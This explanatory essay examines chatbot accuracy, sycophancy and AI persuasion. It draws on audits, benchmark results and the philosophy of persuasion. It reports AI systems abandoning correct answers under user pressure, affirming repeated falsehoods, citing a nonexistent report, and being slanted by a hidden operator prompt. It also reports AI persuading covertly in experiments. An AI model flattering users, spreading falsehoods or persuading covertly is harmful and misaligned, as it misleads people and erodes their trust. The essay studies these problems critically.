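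Chatbots are less accurate on questions that require more reasoning. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but the strongest scored only 71% to 77% when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. An AI has to make similar judgments in a debunking dialogue, where people bring their own evidence. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so Swahili speakers would get nearly twice as many wrong answers.

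The highest error rates come from audits of recent news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims spreading online. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, 10% of Claude's answers contained a falsehood, compared with 17% of Gemini's, 40% of ChatGPT's and 57% of those from Inflection's chatbot Pi. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, at just over 28% in January 2026.

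A July 2026 test compared chatbots with search engines, the main alternative. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The six chatbots most used in the US correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a false story less often than ordinary search results did. Search results counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links.

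These figures don't establish a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring all differed. They also don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, because the auditors picked falsehoods in circulation. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unrepresentative, which is a fair objection to reading the results as a general error rate. But people do ask chatbots such questions when the answers matter. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users asked chatbots to verify reports and got more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

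A chatbot can also mislead users by citing a real paper that has been retracted. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. Its "one authoritative citation" for a question about the immune system was a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and scientists make the same mistake, since 60 of the second paper's 529 citations came after the retraction. But a user who checked whether either paper existed would have found it, and might have trusted the chatbot more.

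### Errors that vary from one try to the next

A chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the next. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* describes a test in which researchers gave an AI a set of scientific statements and asked it ten times whether each one was true. In 2025, it gave the same answer all ten times for 73% of the statements.

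*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports better results on 270 questions about computer security and privacy. Over ten runs, GPT 5.5 gave consistent, though not necessarily correct, answers to 97.0% of them, Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% and Claude 4.7 to 92.2%. The inconsistencies could still matter. In one run, Gemini recommended stricter settings for private files on a Linux computer, while in another it kept the looser defaults. The two tests used different questions and definitions of consistency, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

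Asking again is an easy way to catch this sort of error. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that the second answer is usually better if the user also asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources.

### Errors that many chatbots share

Asking a chatbot again won't help if it makes the same mistake every time, and asking a different chatbot may not help either. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) listed errors that chatbots had made about news and online images. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini said that a video of a September 2025 march in London was from May 2026.

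Some of this agreement may be coincidence. An image is either real or fake, so two chatbots that are guessing will often make the same mistake. When more answers were possible, the mistakes sometimes differed. For example, Grok mistook a video of a community event in Blackburn for a city council meeting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook it for a notorious parish council meeting from 2020. Full Fact's list of mistakes also doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong.

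Models are most likely to share errors when they depend on the same poor sources. In a working paper that NPR describes, the political scientist Morgan Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. But publishing a correction isn't always enough, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the march after Full Fact had written about it.

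A government can create a shortage of reliable sources. A study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls so much of what is published in Chinese. It found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Models from different companies could acquire the same slant this way without any company intending it.

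### Giving way to the user

Users can also lead chatbots into error. UNESCO and University College London asked 15 models questions about climate science, then objected to their correct answers. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally cited invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and about 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. That figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct answers, though one of the lead author's remarks to UN News might suggest that models gave way eight times out of ten.

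According to Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026), the UNESCO report doesn't give separate results for each model in this experiment. Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only ChatGPT gave in. It stopped correcting Illingworth after being told that it was talking to a scientist.

Chatbots can also affirm a false claim when a user keeps repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four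 of 5,000). The other four models stayed below 1.5%.

The average for GPT-3.5 does not show how steadily it got worse with repetition. It affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth, and it sometimes alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Few people repeat themselves 50 times, so the first figure is a better guide to ordinary use. All of these models are old. Pressure probably caused many of the errors. The University of Arizona's *Study* reports that when the researchers showed models their own mistakes in a new conversation, four of the seven corrected every one. Those models evidently had the right information but did not always use it.

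Newer models differ widely in how they respond to being told they are wrong. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers answered four models' replies with "You are wrong!", whether or not the replies were wrong.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
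| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 14 | 18 | 77 |

After the objection, Claude abandoned 71% of its correct answers and Gemini only 8%. Llama abandoned 19%, almost as large a share as GPT-5.2, but still ended up with slightly more correct answers overall, mainly because it had so many wrong ones to correct.

Other tests rank the companies differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to repetition in the Arizona study. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. Claude again resisted best when a user nudged it toward a falsehood, while Gemini accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. The versions and tasks differed, so a user can't rely on a company's reputation for resisting pressure.

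A model that backs down easily is unlikely to talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory. In the debunking trials, the AI had instructions to keep arguing when participants objected. Without those instructions, it may agree with a believer who objects and leave them more confident. Asking neutrally, without first stating an opinion, is probably the best protection.

### Slants set by the operator

The company that runs a chatbot can also change its answers through training or the system prompt. FitzGerald and colleagues note that in May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions from users on X by writing about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's prompt. The change affected many users at the same time, and they could not see the instruction that caused it.

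People noticed this slant because it was clumsy. If Grok had made the claim only when users asked about South Africa, it would have been much harder to distinguish from an ordinary error. To detect a subtler slant, auditors would have to ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly over time and compare any sudden change with the answers from other companies' chatbots. Asking the same chatbot again after the change would be little help, since the instruction would still be in place.

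Companies' choices about their chatbots matter even when nobody asks for falsehoods, just as they did when researchers told GPT-5.2 and its rivals to promote conspiracy theories. Grok's Fun Mode, an openly advertised setting, made the chatbot more evasive about whether a theory was true. Google's stock replies kept Gemini from saying anything false about elections, but gave a curious user no reason to doubt a theory.

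### What people come to believe

Audits examine what a chatbot wrote, but even a correct reply may leave a reader's false belief in place. In NPR's test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France by citing a magazine report that did not exist. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and a reader could easily have stopped before then.

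*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closest to measuring both the replies and their effect. Researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests that contained a false statement. In one version, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement. In another, a professor asked for academic papers. The user never asked whether the statement was true, and the models challenged it in only 65.3% of their replies. They challenged it less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend.

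Many of the challenges were easy to miss. In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed criticism with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained criticism.

The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the false statement's accuracy before and after reading them. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement false, with no praise or agreement, reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, fewer than half of the final ratings marked the statement as inaccurate (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German). After indirect criticism, the share was about 29% in both languages. Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only after replies that mixed agreement with indirect criticism.

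To disguise the purpose of the study, the researchers asked participants to pick out useful search terms, which may have distracted them from the correction. Ordinary users are often looking for something other than a correction too, so an audit that counts any challenge as a success will overestimate how many people a chatbot corrects. The participants also read replies to questions they hadn't asked, about technical subjects they may not have cared about, so the results may not apply to people with a strong belief and a question of their own.

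No field study appears to have recorded both what chatbots told people in everyday conversations and what those people believed afterwards. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes after long use in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, but they chose which side the chatbot took. Chat histories alone would not be enough to show that a chatbot changed someone's beliefs, because people who ask about a conspiracy theory may already be inclined to believe it.

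Chance errors offer a way around this problem. If two people ask the same question and a chatbot happens to answer only one of them correctly, they have in effect been randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. Volunteers could share their chat histories and rate related claims a month later. The researchers would rerun each volunteer's question many times to find the questions that chatbots answer correctly only some of the time. They would then compare the beliefs of people who got right and wrong answers, and correct anyone who had been misled. Since the newer models are fairly consistent, the study would need many volunteers. It also couldn't measure the effect of errors that a chatbot makes every time, because nobody would have received the right answer.

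## Theory: what a convincing AI argument is worth, and whether it respects the listener

Someone who can't check a chatbot's facts can still ask how often it would make the same case if the case were wrong. If it argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths, the fact that it argues for a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets the listener calculate how much to change their confidence in the claim.

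### What an argument is worth if you can't check it

Suppose a listener thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false. An operator tosses a coin to decide whether a chatbot will argue for the theory or against it, and the listener then hears the chatbot argue for it. The listener knows about the coin toss and the chatbot's habits, but can't judge any of the facts it presents.

Imagine first a compliant chatbot. It argues for its assigned side 99% of the time when that side is true and 97% of the time when it is false, and otherwise refuses. If the theory is true, the probability of hearing a case for it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, since the coin must fall the right way and the chatbot must comply. If the theory is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485. The listener thought both possibilities equally likely, so the probability that the theory is true is now:

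0.495 / (0.495 + 0.485) = 0.505

However good the argument sounded, the listener should move from 50% to 50.5%.

A hypothetical reluctant chatbot also argues for a true side 99% of the time when assigned one. When assigned a false side, it argues for that side only 21.4% of the time and switches to the true side 62.5% of the time. A listener therefore hears a case for a true theory if the coin assigns the chatbot to that theory and it complies, or if the coin assigns it to the opposite side and it switches. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8075. The listener hears a case for a false theory only if the coin assigns the chatbot to it and the chatbot complies, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.214 = 0.107.

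0.8075 / (0.8075 + 0.107) = 0.883

The listener should now be about 88% sure, even if the two chatbots used exactly the same words. An open refusal would be even stronger evidence. If the reluctant chatbot refuses to argue for a false theory 15.6% of the time and for a true one 1% of the time, a listener who hears it refuse should be 94% sure that the theory is false.

The coin toss, the listener's starting point and how the AI behaves when arguing the true side are assumptions. The other rates are how often models did these things when researchers told them to promote conspiracy theories. The 97% is from Claude Opus 4.6, and the rest are from GPT-5.2. Using these rates here means treating all those theories as false, though only most of them were.

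It also means assuming that GPT-5.2 avoids falsehoods in general, but it may avoid only conspiracy theories. In that case it would also argue against a real conspiracy such as MK Ultra, and the listener would learn from its arguments only that the theory sounds like a conspiracy theory, which they already knew. The right answer would then be 50%, not 88%. Researchers could test this by telling the model to argue against little-known conspiracies that really happened.

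In the first two studies in which an AI argued both sides, people moved by 12 to 14 points whichever side it took. If GPT-4o was about as compliant as the compliant chatbot, a listener who knew how the researchers had chosen its side, and couldn't judge any of its facts, should have moved by about half a point. The participants didn't know how its side was chosen, and they could judge some of what they read, so they weren't necessarily unreasonable to move further. But the AI's choice of side can't justify a change of 12 to 14 points, so the justification would have to come from its arguments.

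### Checking some of the claims

Most listeners can check some of the AI's claims. In the first of those studies, 26.5% of the AI's claims were false when it promoted a theory and 11.8% when it debunked one. Suppose an AI makes false claims at the first rate when it argues for a false side and at the second when it argues for a true one. Our undecided listener checks one claim at random and finds it true. This happens 88.2% of the time when the AI is right and 73.5% of the time when it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 88.2/73.5, or 1.2. The listener's probability that the AI is right should rise from 50% to about 55%.

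If the claims are independent, each further true claim multiplies the odds by 1.2. Five true claims would take the listener to 71%, and ten to 86%. One false claim, checked first, would take them to 31%, so it outweighs four true ones. In practice, errors probably cluster in the same conversations, which makes each extra check less informative. Checking the claim that the argument depends on is also better than picking one at random.

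None of this works against an AI that says only true things. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, describe a small-scale example. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window says so, that today is a weekday, and that several regular customers have mentioned no unusual closure. Charles could confirm every one of these facts and still wrongly believe the shop is open, unless he walked round the corner to look.

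### How selected evidence misleads

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what a propagandist can achieve by sharing evidence selectively. The model draws on the example of the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet stressing favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In the model, an established treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, but scientists don't know at first whether the new one is better or worse. They test it, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out skeptical. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

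A small example shows why this is so effective. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the only alternative anyone considers is that it works 45% of the time, and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. Fifteen of them see six successes and five see four, which is typical, because about a quarter of experiments this size point the wrong way by chance. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Someone who starts out 50% sure and sees all 200 patients, with 110 successes and 90 failures, should end up 98% sure that the new treatment is better. Someone who starts out the same way but sees only the five disappointing experiments, with 20 successes and 30 failures, will end up only 12% sure, even though every result they saw was real and their arithmetic was correct.

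In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the new treatment was much better, or if each experiment was large. With 1,000 patients per experiment, a treatment that works 55% of the time would look worse than the old one less than once in 1,000 experiments. But if policymakers listened to a fixed number of scientists, they often did worse when there were more scientists overall, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. Like the propagandist, a chatbot can draw on an enormous literature for facts that seem to support almost any theory.

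Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a "fair" journalist who reports one result for each side. Policymakers still moved toward the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked results at random. A chatbot that treats a conspiracy theory as one side of a debate, as Grok often did, could slow its users in the same way, even if nobody intends it to persuade.

These are simulations, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. The policymakers are also naive, because they never suspect that anyone has filtered what they see. Suppose instead that a listener knows there were 20 experiments and that the propagandist passes on every disappointing result. If the listener receives only five, that number alone should make them about 94% sure that the new treatment is better, because they would expect about ten if it were worse.

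Selected evidence misleads people when they don't know what it was selected from. Someone who has heard six suspicious facts about 9/11 doesn't know how many equally suspicious facts a determined searcher would find about any event of that size.

Selecting evidence can be risky even when it is well meant. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, points out that what a person should believe depends on all their evidence, and that pieces of evidence can interact in complex ways. For example, a chatbot might leave out a real failing of the official 9/11 investigation to avoid encouraging someone who believes in a conspiracy. If that person later learned of the failing, they could take the omission as a sign of a cover-up and distrust everything else the chatbot had told them.

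### Persuading someone who knows the rules

Knowing how a persuader selects evidence helps a listener, but the persuader can still influence what the listener does. Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, the persuader commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the listener knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

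Suppose a shopper thinks a supplement has a 20% chance of working and will buy it only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller designs a chatbot that always recommends the supplement if it works and recommends it a quarter of the time if it doesn't. The chatbot will then recommend it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The supplement works in half of those cases, so a shopper who knows how the chatbot was designed and hears a recommendation is exactly 50% sure and buys. This chatbot makes a sale 40% of the time without fooling the shopper, while one that recommended only supplements that work would make a sale 20% of the time.

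The seller can't, however, raise the shopper's belief on average. The shopper ends at 50% in four cases out of ten and at 0% in the other six, which averages to the original 20%. For the same reason, an operator whose chatbot promoted a theory regardless of the facts would gain nothing from listeners who knew it did so and couldn't judge its claims.

A system prompt is a rule of this kind, because the operator sets it before the conversation begins. But users usually can't see it. Publishing it would help them discount the argument, although they would also need to know how the model behaves when it follows the prompt.

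### The case for refusing to be convinced

If you can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject, perhaps you should ignore them all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes coming to this view after reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, whose account of the ancient world seemed obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to those. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of these convincing arguments had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

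This is another form of the calculation for the compliant chatbot. If a false argument would sound just as convincing as a true one, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it's true, and the listener should keep their original belief. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* gives a similar example of someone choosing between two diets, each backed by scientific arguments. Since the person can't weigh the arguments, they may follow whichever diet they heard about first.

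This policy protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. A conspiracy believer who followed it would ignore a debunking dialogue and stay at 80%. Alexander acknowledges this problem, noting that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. He also says that only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic assumption is wrong.

A law student commenting on the essay gave an example that supports it. Nearly everyone involved in compulsory sterilization in the US had very convincing arguments for it, and when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Butler gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether he saw a flaw in the arguments or just refused to be moved by them.

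Alexander's fallback is also deference, as he more or less admits. He gives up judging Velikovsky's arguments and trusts archaeologists instead, so his belief about the Bronze Age is unearned, though probably true. The useful question for someone in his position is which source to trust. A chatbot might be a reasonable choice if it reliably reported what archaeologists think.

The policy is strictly correct only when true and false arguments are equally convincing. In short conversations with people who were unsure, they were about equally convincing on average, which supports Alexander. But people were less persuaded by some invalid explanations, and very large changes of mind were more common after debunking than after promotion. A listener who can check a few claims or spot a bad inference should therefore change their mind somewhat, though usually by less than the argument seems to warrant.

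Many people hardly change their minds when an AI tries to persuade them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 barely moved. The other 40 typically moved a long way early on, then partly back. We can't tell from the ratings whether the 44 had weighed the arguments and found them weak or had decided in advance not to change their minds.

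Reasonable people can also respond differently to the same facts. Freeborn (2026) notes in *Change My View* that in Bayesian models with several connected beliefs, shared evidence can push people further apart if their background assumptions differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on the World Trade Center is strong evidence to someone who trusts the institute, but to someone who thinks the institute would have published the same report either way, the report is worth no more than the compliant chatbot's argument. To persuade this second person, an AI has to address their distrust first or find evidence that doesn't depend on the institute.

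### A thousand advisers or one

In two hypothetical towns of 1,000 people each, everyone asks a chatbot the same yes-or-no question, and each chatbot gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. In one town, each person uses a different chatbot, and the chatbots' errors are independent. In the other, everyone uses the same chatbot and gets the same answer. On average, 50 people in each town get a wrong answer, so someone who cares only about their own accuracy has no reason to prefer either town.

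| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people misled | 50 | 50 |
| Usual outcome | About 36 to 64 misled | Nobody misled (95% of the time) |
| Chance that most people are misled | Practically zero | 5% |
| Chance of a wrong answer after asking three people and taking the majority view | 0.7% | 5% |

The towns differ in how well people can correct one another. With independent advisers, a person can usually catch an error by asking three neighbors. With a shared adviser, the neighbors only repeat what the person has already heard, and a person who doesn't realize this will also become overconfident when they agree. Agreement among three independent advisers should make an undecided person more than 99.9% confident, but hearing one adviser three times justifies only 95% confidence. In an election, an error shared by a majority can also change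 the result, while 50 scattered errors rarely would.

Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, since different companies' models make some of the same mistakes. Even a little overlap makes the majority much less reliable. Suppose each adviser is wrong 5% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from a bad source that misleads all of them. The majority of three will then be wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as with fully independent advisers.

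One advantage of sharing an adviser is that a single correction can fix an error for everybody. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worry that one system could tell personalized lies to millions of people, but they think institutions could monitor AI systems more effectively than they can monitor people. They propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements an AI should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. But whoever decides what counts as false would also become a shared adviser, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the process.

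### Is it enough to give people reasons?

Pressing an argument on someone can be disrespectful even when the argument is good evidence. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, gives the example of a doctor who argues at length for a device to manage a patient's chronic condition. The patient may be right to accept the arguments, but the doctor may still have wronged them by pressing so hard, since the doctor controls their treatment and knows little about living with the device.

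Many philosophers have assumed that persuading people with reasons is harmless because it leaves them free to make up their own minds. In the clearest cases, as Mitchell and Douglas define them, one person brings another to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, the other adopts it because they recognize those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Only facts count as reasons, so an AI that invents its evidence doesn't meet this definition.

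Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that withholding reasons from someone can be more insulting than offering them. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He is about to give her the evidence from his lecture, but decides that she is too irrational to weigh it and says nothing. Galley thinks David treats her paternalistically, because he assumes without trying that she can't follow an argument. People do something similar when they dismiss conspiracy believers as beyond reason. An operator who has a chatbot answer believers' evidence in detail at least treats them as people who can respond to evidence.

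Mitchell and Douglas accept that persuading people with reasons is often harmless, but argue that it can be wrong unless something more important justifies it. It may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone who has no business persuading them. Daphne's argument meets their definition of rational persuasion but still deceives Charles. They also discuss Claudia Mills's example of a politician who promises jobs to conservative workers. He mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian group, and doesn't tell that group about his planned cuts to AIDS research. Each audience hears true and relevant things, but he has chosen them to win votes.

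A debunking chatbot also tailors its message, and much of this is innocent, since any good tutor would respond to the evidence a person has given. The politician's tailoring is objectionable because he leaves things out to keep his listeners from changing their minds. Whether a chatbot does the same is a useful test, but applying it usually requires knowing the chatbot's instructions.

### Persuasion as paternalism

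The philosopher George Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. In his main example, as McKenna recounts it, Claire is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. Even if his arguments are good, hearing them too soon and from her father makes it harder for Claire to think the question through for herself, and the decision becomes less her own.

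Others agree that something is wrong in Tsai's examples but disagree about what. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, thinks that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Galley replies that the examples depend on things other than the reasons, such as who gives them and how. On this view, persuaders go wrong when they talk with an air of authority and leave the listener no room to argue back.

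If Galley is right, a chatbot could do better than Peter. It has no power over Claire, and she can argue with it for as long as she likes or close the window. But it can still pressure her by replying faster and at greater length than she can take in, as the AI may have done in the experiment with champion debaters.

Tsai's objection applies best to personal decisions and moral questions, where it matters that people reach their own answer. It is much weaker for conspiracy theories, because whether the moon landing happened is a question of fact rather than personal choice, and most believers had thought about their theory before a chatbot argued with them. Whether the condition about distrust is met depends on how the operator acts. An operator who gives believers evidence openly seems to trust them to judge it, but one who hides the chatbot's aim because people might resist it does not.

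Political beliefs are a harder case. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people often keep such beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to their family or community, and also regard them as proof of their own good judgment. A persuader then has three options, each at least somewhat disrespectful. Ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive, raising them is insulting because it implies that the person doesn't hold the belief on its merits, and using them without saying so is manipulative.

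One version of the AI in the election-fraud trial covertly appealed to participants' values. Marshall doesn't think political persuasion is generally wrong, and accepts that fully informed consent could remove the disrespect. Visitors to the public DebunkBot website come close to giving such consent, since they know its purpose.

### Teachers and advocates

People often accept one-sided and unequal persuasion from other people. A teacher knows far more than the students and decides what they read. Weatherall and colleagues point out that these choices depend on the teacher's own beliefs, so even honest teachers can act as unwitting propagandists. If unequal knowledge alone made persuasion illegitimate, nearly all teaching would be illegitimate.

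Teaching is acceptable partly because of how good teachers use their advantage in knowledge. They aim to leave students able to think about the subject on their own, and they test whether this has worked. They may also hold back their own opinion at first so that students can consider an idea for themselves, as Mitchell and Douglas, following Tsai, recommend. A debunking chatbot has the same advantage in knowledge, but it typically argues for its conclusion from the first message, and it never checks what the person has understood.

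One-sided persuasion isn't necessarily wrong. A defense lawyer looks for facts that help the client and leaves the rest to the prosecution. This doesn't wrong the jury, because the jurors know whose side the lawyer is on, the prosecution will supply what is missing, and a judge enforces rules against lying. Without the prosecution, the same speech would be much more dangerous, even if every juror knew whose side the lawyer was on.

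Persuasion becomes a problem when the persuader poses as a neutral teacher. A court would not let a lawyer address the jury as a neutral expert. In the 2024 debunking experiments, participants expected a neutral AI but talked to one instructed to persuade them. The researchers had a good purpose and were usually right about the theories. But a company or campaign could use the same arrangement for a worse purpose, and the person in the conversation would have no way to tell which purpose it served.

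Giving people relevant reasons openly can still be enough in light of these comparisons, but "openly" has to cover more than the reasons. The listener also needs to know which side the AI is arguing for and have some access to the facts it left out. An operator could disclose the AI's instructions and add the main evidence against its position, or let a second AI argue the other side. Disclosing the AI's aim had no clear effect on debunking in *Just the Facts*, so operators with a good case may lose little persuasiveness by being honest about it, though they could lose more with fuller disclosure.

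Advocates and teachers are also invited to do what they do, because clients hire advocates and students enroll with teachers. Mitchell and Douglas say that without standing of this kind, even someone with excellent reasons may not be entitled to offer them. People who ask a chatbot to challenge their view of immigration have given it that standing. But a chatbot that tries to change people's politics when they only asked for help with a cover letter lacks it, and wrongs them even if everything it tells them is true.
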